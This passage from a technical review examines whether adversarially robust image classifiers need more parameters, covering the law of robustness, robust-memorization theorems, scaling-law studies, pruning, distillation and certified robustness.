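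The ℓ∞ norm is more demanding. Yu, Gao and Zhang proved that a network narrower than d cannot robustly memorize every dataset at every ratio below 1. Kim and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that the first layer needs at least min{N − 1, d} neurons for any ratio above 1/2. For lower ratios, the bound of about ρ²d still holds. With the dimension and ℓ∞ ratio of CIFAR-10, it requires about 260 neurons. Image networks can easily meet this, since a convolutional layer that keeps the image's resolution has 32 × 32 = 1,024 neurons in every channel. The bound is for the worst dataset with that ratio, so photographs may need fewer.

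### Finding a robust fit

These theorems show that a network exists, but not that training would find it. Yu, Gao and Zhang proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer network with two hidden neurons can robustly memorize a given dataset at a given radius. Their much larger network is easy to construct because its weights follow directly from the examples. But it has 2N + 1 layers, or about two million for a million examples, so it does not resemble a network that anyone would train.

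Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training reaches a low robust training loss in sufficiently wide two-layer networks. Their proof requires a very large width, which for one type of unit grows at least as fast as (1/η)^(d+1), where η is the target loss. They expect a much smaller width to be enough.

### Why the law of robustness asks for more

The law of robustness implies that a smooth fit to N noisy labels in d dimensions takes about Nd parameters, while robust memorization at small robustness ratios takes only √N. These results are compatible because a network can be constant on the ball around each training point and very steep between the balls. In the construction of Kim and colleagues, the rounding step rises by 1 within a band of width 1/(4N), so its slope is at least 4N, or 4 million for a million examples. The law also assumes that parameters are at most polynomial in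 size, but a memorizer with √N parameters needs weights of about √N bits, which can be exponentially large.

Yu, Gao and Zhang also studied robust memorization with a limit on the Lipschitz constant. If the ℓ∞ separation is λ, any function that fits labels of ±1 has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at least 2/λ. They reach this minimum with essentially the same sum of bumps that nearly attains the law's bound, but with distances measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The network takes about Nd·log d parameters, each at most on the order of the largest input coordinate plus 1/λ. They also give a dataset that two-layer networks of a certain width can robustly memorize at every ratio below 1, but not always with the matching Lipschitz constant, so limiting the Lipschitz constant is a stricter requirement than keeping labels constant on balls.

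### What a robust fit implies for new inputs

Robust memorization concerns only the N balls around the training examples, and new inputs may lie outside all of them, as with the sum of bumps. Low robust error on new inputs can take far more parameters. For 50,000 examples in 55 dimensions, Nd is 2.75 million, whereas the exponential lower bound of Li and colleagues for their grid example is about a billion parameters.

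Yu and colleagues show that when robust memorization of the training set is much harder than ordinary memorization, networks that minimize the ordinary training loss have an upper bound, possibly a low one, on their robust accuracy on new inputs. But fitting the training set robustly does not guarantee robustness on new inputs. Gao and colleagues remark that extra capacity seems to lower the robust training loss much more than it improves robustness on new inputs.

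## What happens when adversarially trained models are made larger

Theorems about robust fitting concern the smallest network that could fit the data robustly. Experimenters cannot search for that network directly, so they adversarially train networks of several sizes and compare their robust accuracy on new images. Larger networks nearly always do better, but the gains are often small. Larger networks are usually more accurate on unaltered images too, so the trend alone does not show that robustness requires a larger network than ordinary accuracy does.

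### Small networks that learn nothing

Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network for MNIST, which had two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 neurons. They then repeatedly doubled the width of every layer. Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so the smallest network has about 13,000 and one 16 times as wide has about 3 million.

The adversary could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Small networks learned to recognize digits through ordinary training, but under adversarial training they gave the same digit for every image, which is right about 10% of the time. Larger networks learned to recognize digits under adversarial training too. The one with 3 million parameters had a robust accuracy of 93.2% against a single attack of 40 steps, and 89.3% against 20 attacks of 100 steps each.

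This collapse is the result on size most specific to robustness, because the same network is large enough for the ordinary task. But it shows only that training failed. A robust network of that size may still exist, and gradient descent may fail to find it because the attack is too strong for a network that has not yet learned anything.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The wider network fitted the perturbed training images better and reached a robust accuracy of 46%. Adversarial training still lowered its accuracy on unaltered images, to 87.3% from the 95.2% it reached with ordinary training.

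### Depth and width on photographs

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) tested the effect of depth on ImageNet. They adversarially trained ResNets with 152 to 638 layers at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255 and attacked each one with 2,000 steps of projected gradient descent.

| Layers | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
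| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Xie and Yuille found that going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy under adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of standard accuracy under ordinary training. They conclude that networks usually considered deep are still shallow for adversarial training.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because ordinary training had less room for improvement. The ordinarily trained 152-layer network already reached 78.9%, so a gain of half a point removes about 2% of its errors, while the 2.4-point gain in robust accuracy removes about 4% of the robust errors. The adversarially trained networks also improved on unaltered images, by slightly more than they did under attack. Their robust accuracy was 68% of their standard accuracy at 152 layers and 69% at 638, so the deeper networks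 recognized more images, but an image they recognized was hardly more likely to be classified correctly under attack.

Some changes that added no parameters raised robust accuracy more than adding layers did. When Xie and Yuille stopped mixing unaltered images into the training of the 152-layer network, its robust accuracy rose from 20.9% to 39.2%. They attribute the difference to a layer that rescales signals using averages over many images, which works badly when perturbed and unaltered images are averaged together.

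Their percentages are not comparable with those of later models, because their adversary had to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class for each image. Most later work on ImageNet uses a radius of 4/255 and counts any wrong class as a success for the adversary. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes this later attack as harder to resist.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2020) varied the depth and width of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. The networks' names give the number of layers and a multiplier for the width. With plain adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 50.8% for WRN-28-10, which has 36 million parameters, to 52.9% for WRN-34-20, which has 186 million. Depth seemed to help more than width, since a WRN-46-15 did about one point better than a WRN-28-20 that took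 equally long to train.

Gowal and colleagues then combined a larger network, WRN-70-16, with the TRADES loss, a different activation function and weight averaging during training. This beat the previous record by 3.46 points. A WRN-34-20, the same size as the previous record holder, achieved 3.12 of those points with the new training methods, so the larger network added only 0.34. Adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier had a bigger effect than either change, raising the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 7.6 points.

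### Estimates from the law of robustness

By the law of robustness, fitting n noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant of about 1 takes on the order of nd parameters, where d is the input dimension. Bubeck and Sellke compared this number with the MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call highly speculative. As they read the results, robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% at 3 million.

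MNIST has 60,000 training images. Bubeck and Sellke take the effective dimension to be between 15 and 150, and multiplying the two gives between 900,000 and 9 million parameters. This estimate overlaps with the range in which the networks became robust. Bubeck and Sellke find it far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per example, which they put at about 10,000 parameters.

The agreement depends heavily on the choice of dimension. The estimates the paper cites put MNIST slightly above 10 dimensions, which makes nd a little over 600,000. Using all 784 pixels would make it 47 million. The classical rule of one parameter per example also does better than the paper suggests. It gives 60,000 parameters, about a third of the size at which robust accuracy jumps, while the lower end of the paper's own range is 4.5 times that size. Because each network was about four times larger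 than the last, the experiment cannot locate the jump precisely enough to choose between the two rules.

The calculation also treats every label as noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the noise level as the error of a good ordinary model, which is about 2% on MNIST. Suppose a small smooth model fits 98% of the labels and the network has to memorize only the other 1,200. With one bump per memorized image, this takes about 1,200·d extra parameters, or between 18,000 and 180,000 for the same range of dimensions.

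Bubeck and Sellke also point out that the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, whereas Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke use 14 million images with about 200,000 coordinates each, and guess that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude lower than 200,000. They estimate that a robust model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while robust networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggest that good robust models for ImageNet may not exist yet simply because current networks are too small.

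This forecast is even more sensitive to the dimension. The lower end, 10¹⁰, corresponds to about 700 dimensions, but one of the cited studies estimates about 40 for ImageNet. The forecast also depends on the number of images, and researchers usually train and test robust models on a 1,000-class subset of ImageNet with about 1.28 million training images. The table gives nd for both dataset sizes.

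| Training images | nd for d = 40 | nd for d = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 560 million | 28 billion |
| 1.28 million | 51 million | 2.6 billion |

Assuming 40 dimensions, existing networks were already large enough, even for all 14 million images, so the forecast of a large shortfall comes from the guess about the dimension rather than the theorem.

### The forecast and later models

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four strong ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The last column gives their accuracy against AutoAttack at the same radius, measured on 1,000 images.

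| Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Robust accuracy rises by 20 points as size increases a little more than fourfold. It also rises as a share of standard accuracy, from 59% to 78%, which it did not do in Xie and Yuille's networks. But the networks also differ in design, and the ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule with weaker alterations of the training images.

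*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. The best robust accuracy was about 64% on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, and 75.28% on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The best ordinary classifiers reached standard accuracies of 91.0% on ImageNet and 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

Swin-L has about a fiftieth as many parameters as the lower end of the ImageNet forecast, yet it classifies more than 60% of the images correctly under attack. Whether this counts against the forecast depends on what a "good" robust model is. If a good model must be nearly as accurate under attack as ordinary classifiers are without one, no model on the leaderboard qualifies. That is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it, since a shortage of data or a poor training method would leave the same gap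 in accuracy.

### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

Published models differ in data, training time and technique as well as size, so comparing them does not show the effect of size alone. Scaling-law studies separate the effects of these factors by training many networks under controlled conditions and fitting a formula to the results.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss, the number of attack steps, the activation function and the length of training, and gave some networks a million generated images. They then took the best robust accuracy at each level of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, and fitted the formula

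robust accuracy (in %) = 50.86 · compute^0.01

Ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 66% would take about 14,000 times the compute, though this estimate is rough because the exponent is rounded. Debenedetti and colleagues note that ordinary training benefits much more from compute. The choice of loss and the averaging of weights had a large influence on robust accuracy when models were trained without generated images, but they mattered less, and model size mattered more, when generated images were used.

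Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more data. They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. With few exceptions, each network saw each image only once. For a given quality of images, one of their formulas for the loss under attack is

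loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second as the data grow, and E remains however large both become. If the data stay fixed, a larger network therefore helps less and less, and so do more data for a network of fixed size.

Minimizing this loss for a given amount of compute gives the best combination of model size N and amount of data D. With good images, the best N and D both grow roughly as the square root of compute. With the poorest images, more of the compute should go into size. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it had seen. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. Its robust accuracy was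 71.6%, about one point higher than the previous record holder's.

The best network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, a WRN-94-16 with roughly 365 million parameters, reached 73.7% robust accuracy. Under their formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They estimate that human performance is about the same, and that matching it would take 10³⁰ operations, compared with somewhat over 10²¹ for their best network. If the best way to divide computation between network size and data still held at that scale, this would require a network with several trillion parameters, trained on some 20 trillion images.

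The 90% limit may come from the attack rather than the networks. Three of the researchers tried to classify the 2,629 perturbed images that had fooled the best network, and on average they got about 64% right. If people recognize all the images that the network recognized, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the original object was no longer recognizable or the image now seemed to show a different class.

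A radius of 8/255 is therefore enough to change what people see in some CIFAR-10 images, even though Yang and colleagues found that photographs of different classes are much further apart than that. A larger network cannot be expected to recover the original labels of these images. When Bartoldson and colleagues excluded the invalid images, the robust accuracy of their best network rose from 73.7% to 79.5%. However, the study is small and its attack targeted the network rather than people, so it does not measure how robust human vision is.

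### Whether more examples require larger networks

The law of robustness predicts that, for a fixed Lipschitz constant, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of noisy labels the model fits. If the number of examples grows elevenfold and the model stays the same size, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rises by a factor of √11, or about 3.3.

Gowal and colleagues made almost exactly this change when they added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10's 50,000, and WRN-28-10 became more robust on new images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on about 300 million different generated images. Even if these images have an effective dimension of only 10, nd is 3 billion, about eight times the number of parameters in the network. Yet the network was more robust than any earlier one on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

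The theorem still holds, because it applies only to a model whose training error is below the noise level. A network that is trained on most images only once or twice has little opportunity to memorize their labels. It can become robust by learning what the images of each class have in common, without fitting the noise. So nd is not a general minimum size for robust networks. The most robust ones seem to fall outside the theorem because their training error stays too high, rather than being large enough to satisfy its bound.

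Robust training accuracy, which measures how well a network fits its training set under attack, is a closer test of the theorems. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes adversarial training of networks of several sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using from 1,000 images up to the full training set. For most versions of MNIST, robust training accuracy fell as the training set grew, while robust test accuracy rose. On CIFAR-10, robust training accuracy was still increasing at the largest network size.

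Both trends are consistent with the idea that fitting more examples robustly takes more parameters. They are equally consistent with the theorems on robust memorization, which do not require the network to be smooth between the examples. Telling the theories apart would require measuring how the size of the smallest network that fits n examples robustly grows with n and with the effective dimension, which none of these studies did.

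*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* comes closer to the law's setting because its networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Their certified robust accuracy kept improving as generated images enlarged the training set beyond the 50,000 originals, though the gains eventually shrank if the network stayed the same size. Given the law, we would expect difficulties of this kind, since a network that cannot become steeper has to become larger to fit more noisy labels. But the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, which does not involve smoothness, also implies diminishing returns from data at a fixed network size.

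In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the best network size grows almost in proportion to the number of images D, as D^0.92, which resembles the law's prediction. This is weak support for the law, because they note that the same rule holds for language models trained without any adversary. The rule also describes the size that reaches a given loss with the least compute, not the minimum size that can reach it. They calculate that a network half the best size can reach the same loss with about 10% more compute, which means that it needs about 2.2 times as many images. More data can therefore replace parameters, whereas under the law, a model that fits more noisy data needs more parameters.

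### Larger models and other kinds of attack

Some evidence that size brings robustness comes from models trained without an adversary. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models and fits a straight line to the rate at which altered images fool them:

success rate (in %) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

Each tenfold increase in size lowers the success rate by about 13 points. The paper concludes that capacity may matter more than the training method. But the result is an average over random perturbations, geometric masks, common image corruptions, artistic renderings and similar changes. None of these changes is chosen to do the most damage to a particular network, so the success rate is not a robust error as the theorems define it.

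The larger models had often also been trained on more data, so the line does not isolate the effect of size and gives little evidence about how large an adversarially trained network has to be.

In language models, the effect of size also depends on whether training is adversarial. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained models with roughly 10 million to more than 10 billion parameters to classify text. The adversary added text to the input. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With it, larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, but they used more compute to reach the same robustness because a larger model uses more compute to process each example.

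Here, as with images, a larger model makes better use of each adversarial example, but training one is not always the best use of compute. These results do not bear directly on the law of robustness or the bound of Li and colleagues, because adding text is not a small change measured in a norm.

### Which theories the results support

Robust accuracy rises gradually with network size. This fits every theory in which robustness requires a larger network, but it also fits the simpler view that larger networks are better at most tasks. Xie and Yuille's results support the simpler view, because greater depth improved standard and robust accuracy by similar amounts. Diminishing returns and the joint growth of size and data also occur in ordinary training, so they don't support one view over the other.

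The collapse of small MNIST networks is better evidence for hypothesis C, that a robust classifier must be more complex than an accurate one, but it supports a moderate version of the hypothesis. The networks needed perhaps ten times as many parameters to train successfully, far less than the exponential increase in the tasks of Nakkiran and of Li and colleagues. The collapse could also have been caused by a failure of gradient descent.

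If part of an image task resembled those exponentially hard tasks, networks of practical size would make almost no progress on that part, and robust accuracy would plateau. The curves fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues don't plateau below about 90%, and the human study offers another explanation for the remaining 10%. This is some evidence against a large, exponentially hard part in CIFAR-10, but it isn't strong, because the best measured accuracy is about 75% and everything above that is extrapolation.

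The benefits of extra images support hypothesis A, that learning a robust classifier takes more data. Extra images helped without any increase in model size, and often helped more than extra parameters did. However, Debenedetti and colleagues found that model size matters more when there are more images, as Prach and Lampert expected.

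## Whether a small network can be as robust as a large one

When adversarial training fails to make a small network robust, either no setting of the network's weights is robust or training didn't find one. To tell these cases apart, researchers train a large robust network and cut it down to the small size. If the result is robust, then a robust setting exists and training failed to find it. If the result isn't robust, the question stays open, because a better way of cutting the network down might work.

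### Narrow networks cut from wide ones

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, ran this test on the smallest MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which has about 13,000 weights. Direct adversarial training failed again, with 11.35% accuracy. They then combined adversarial training with pruning, starting from a network eight times as wide, with about 820,000 weights. They pruned whole filters, which left an ordinary network the same size as the small one. The pruned network classified 97.3% of the test digits correctly, and 92.2% under attack at a radius of 0.3.

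A robust network of this size therefore exists, and the collapse was a failure of training. Ye and colleagues also tried seven ways of choosing the initial weights, with ten random seeds each. One run in ten escaped the collapse in two set-ups, and none did in the others. Even the networks that escaped were much less accurate than the pruned one. Pruning has to start from a network that can itself be trained. It failed when the starting network was twice as wide as the smallest, a width at which training also collapses.

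This weakens Bubeck and Sellke's comparison of the law of robustness with the MNIST results. Robust accuracy jumps at about 200,000 parameters, the size at which direct training starts to work, but robust networks exist at about a fifteenth of that size.

Pruning helped less on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives standard accuracy and then robust accuracy. The large networks in the table are 16 times as wide as the small ones. LeNet is a simple convolutional network.

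| Task and network | Small, trained directly | Small, best pruned | Large, trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.4% / 11.4% | 97.3% / 92.2% | 99.0% / 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 10.0% / 10.0% | 53.3% / 32.4% | 74.9% / 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 57.2% / 34.4% | 64.5% / 38.0% | 82.7% / 49.3% |

Pruning closed 97% of the gap in robust accuracy on MNIST and 78% for LeNet, where direct training had collapsed. For the ResNet, where direct training worked, it closed only 24%. The small ResNet reached between 37.8% and 38.0% robust accuracy whether the starting network was 2, 4, 8 or 16 times as wide. This suggests a real limit on robust accuracy at that size, at least for this method of pruning.

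A small ResNet is also worse at the ordinary task. With ordinary training, reducing the network's width lowered standard accuracy from 94.8% to 84.2%, about as many percentage points as the pruned network lost in robust accuracy. But as a share of the large network's accuracy, the loss was 11% on the ordinary task and 23% on the robust one.

### Removing individual weights

Pruning can go further when it removes individual weights instead of whole filters. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave every weight of an adversarially trained network an importance score. They adjusted the scores by gradient descent so that the highest-scoring weights formed a network with a low loss under attack. They then removed the other weights and trained the remaining ones further. The table shows their results for VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The control is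 an equally sparse network trained from scratch.

| Weights left | Pruned: standard / robust | From scratch: standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 15.3 million (all) | 82.7% / 51.9% | |
| 1.5 million | 80.5% / 49.5% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
| 770,000 | 78.9% / 48.7% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
| 153,000 | 73.2% / 41.7% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered standard and robust accuracy by about two points each. Removing 99% lowered each by about ten points, which was 11% of the standard accuracy and 20% of the robust accuracy. The sparse networks trained from scratch did worse than the pruned ones at every size, so training caused much of their weakness.

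Pruning lowers accuracy more on ImageNet. Removing 95% of a ResNet-50's weights reduced its standard accuracy from 60.2% to 47.1% and its robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255 from 32.0% to 21.4%.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared the effect of sparsity on ordinary and adversarial training, using a small network trained from scratch. With three quarters of the weights missing, ordinary training reached 92% of the full network's standard accuracy, while adversarial training reached only 74% of the full network's robust accuracy. The difference was smaller for larger networks but did not disappear.

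The more recent *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changes these figures only modestly, raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to about two points. It chooses importance scores for which small changes do not raise the loss much, which makes the selection of weights more stable. With 10% of its weights, a ResNet-18 had 82.1% standard and 50.3% robust accuracy. With 1%, or about 112,000 weights, standard accuracy fell only to 81.5%, while robust accuracy fell to 43.0%.

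Robustness depends on the arrangement of the weights as well as their number. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of VGG-16's filters, robust accuracy fell to 38.0%, lower than after removing 99% of the individual weights. Such differences may be one reason for the contradictory results that Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner noted in their 2023 review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*.

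### Small students of robust teachers

In distillation, a small network (the student) imitates a large one (the teacher). In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained students to match a robust teacher even on perturbed images. The students were clearly more robust than adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found in *DARD* that small students can acquire the robustness of large teachers.

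But a more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports results for ResNet-18 students trained on CIFAR-10 by six distillation methods. Training without a teacher, by the TRADES method, gave 46.5% accuracy against AutoAttack. Depending on the teacher, the students' average accuracy over the six methods ranged from more than three points below this baseline to more than three points above it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) classifies the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues as a bad teacher, although its robust accuracy is 73.7%.

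These failures do not show that a ResNet-18 is too small to do better, since two of the teachers in the 2025 comparison are about the same size. Trained with generated images, they reached 55.5% and 58.5% robust accuracy, up to 12 points above the TRADES baseline. The WRN-94-16 has 29 times as many parameters as the better of the two, and its robust accuracy is 15 points higher. Its standard accuracy is also higher, at 93.7% against 87.4%. The networks also differ in data and training method, so it is unknown how much of this gap comes from size.

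### What pruning can gain under the law of robustness

Pruning might seem to offer a way around the law of robustness, since the choice of which weights to keep also stores information. Theorem 4 of Bubeck and Sellke includes a version for sparse networks that limits this gain. If only s of the p weights are nonzero, then, ignoring constant factors,

Lipschitz constant ≥ Δ·√( nd / (s·log(p·K)) ), where K = 1 + 60WJ/Δ

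As before, Δ is the margin below the noise level, W is the diameter of the parameter region, and J is the output's sensitivity to the parameters.

The proof works by counting functions, as it does for dense networks. There are at most p^s ways to choose the surviving weights. For each choice, about K^s settings of those weights are enough to approximate every function the network can represent. The logarithm of the total is s·(log p + log K), compared with s·log K for a dense network of s weights.

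For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights and WJ/Δ = 10⁶, log p is 16.2 and log K is 17.9. Freely choosing which weights to keep therefore has at most the effect of adding about 0.9 weights for each one kept, which lowers the bound on the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 1.4. Distillation into a fixed small architecture does not lower the bound, because the theorem covers every setting of the student's weights, regardless of how it was trained.

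Choosing which weights to keep can make a network more robust, even if their values are never trained. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) left a network's weights at their random starting values and searched only for a subset to keep, again by gradient descent on the loss under attack. On ImageNet, at a radius of 2/255, a subset of a random ResNet-101 had 40.7% robust accuracy, compared with 37.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 of similar size. Its standard accuracy was also higher, at 60.6% compared with 56.3%.

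The subset contains a quarter of the ResNet-101's 42.5 million weights. Recording which ones takes about 34 million bits, or 3.2 bits per weight kept, whereas the ResNet-18's trained 32-bit weights take 357 million bits. The subset's advantage over the ResNet-18 may come partly from the depth of the ResNet-101, since a subset of a random ResNet-50 did worse than the ResNet-18.

Fu and colleagues found the most robust subsets by searching in adversarially trained networks instead of random ones. They conclude that overparameterization is necessary during adversarial training, which fits the pruning results. The extra weights make it easier to find a robust network, even if most of them can be removed afterwards.

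### Whether the surviving weights are too few for the law

At face value, many of these networks are smaller than the law requires. The robust MNIST network has 13,000 weights, whereas nd is 600,000 even if the effective dimension is 10. Pruning removed whole filters and left an ordinary small network, so the weight count needs no logarithmic allowance for choosing which weights to keep.

The smallest VGG-16 of Sehwag and colleagues has 153,000 weights. They trained it on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500,000 others, so nd is 5.5 million if d = 10. The number of weights times log p is only about 2.5 million. The smallest ResNet-18 of Piras and colleagues is a less clear case. Its 112,000 weights times log p is 1.8 million. This is more than the 500,000 the law requires if d = 10, but far less than the 154 million it requires if d is the number of pixel values.

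Like the results for large networks trained on generated images, this result does not contradict the theorem. A VGG-16 that misclassifies 27% of unaltered test images has probably not memorized the noise in 550,000 training labels. Also, robust accuracy is an average over test images, while the law is about the network's steepest slope at any point.

### Guaranteed robustness

Networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant remove one of these mismatches, because their smoothness is known. If a network's vector of class scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and the highest score exceeds every other by more than √2·L·ε, no ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can change the prediction. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the required lead is about 0.2. Checking this takes a single pass through the network (Brau, Piras et al., 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

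Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, argue that such networks have too little capacity. They started from a ResNet-like design that could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set and gained little from more than about a dozen blocks. They suspect the cause is the method of bounding L, which multiplies the bounds for the separate blocks, so small errors compound. If each of 12 blocks has a bound 5% too high, the product is about 80% too high, and training has to make the network smoother than necessary.

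Adding eight fully connected layers, with about 34 million weights in total, raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.0% to 73.4%. Adding sixteen raised it only to 73.7%. Better control of the Lipschitz constant in these layers raised it to 75.6%, and better use of generated images raised it to 78.1%. Without generated images, the final network reached only 69.2%, so these images mattered more than the added layers.

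Hu and colleagues interpret even the benefit of extra data as a sign of limited capacity. They think generated images are easier to classify, so the network uses less of its capacity on outliers. But Prach and Lampert fitted CIFAR-10 almost perfectly with such a network by training it for a very long time, so some of the apparent lack of capacity may be due to too little training. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) supports this. It found that the number of training passes had the most consistent effect on certified accuracy when extra data were available. It also recommends larger models, which carry little risk of overfitting in that setting.

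Pruning gives further evidence that the number of weights does not always limit robustness. Sehwag and colleagues pruned a convolutional network with 2.46 million weights that had been trained using computed bounds on its outputs to keep its answer stable. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 was 45.5% before pruning, 46.2% with 95% of the weights removed, and 39.4% with 99% removed.

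Certifying robustness can also take more neurons than achieving it. Suppose the label is +1 where two coordinates are both positive and −1 elsewhere, and the score is min(x₁, x₂), which takes one ReLU unit and a linear term. The score's Lipschitz constant is 1, so its value of −1 at (−1, −1) guarantees the answer only for changes smaller than 1, although the boundary is 1.41 away. To certify the full distance, the score would need level curves that are rounded around the origin, where the boundary turns. The level curves of min(x₁, x₂) have sharp corners instead, and a ReLU network needs many more units to round them off.

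*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) demonstrates this on a two-dimensional dataset that a network with two hidden neurons can separate robustly. Certifying nearly all of the points took about a hundred times as many neurons. In this example, the larger network is needed almost entirely because of the certification method. The paper cautions against extrapolating to real data, where the gap would be smaller if the boundary bends less sharply.
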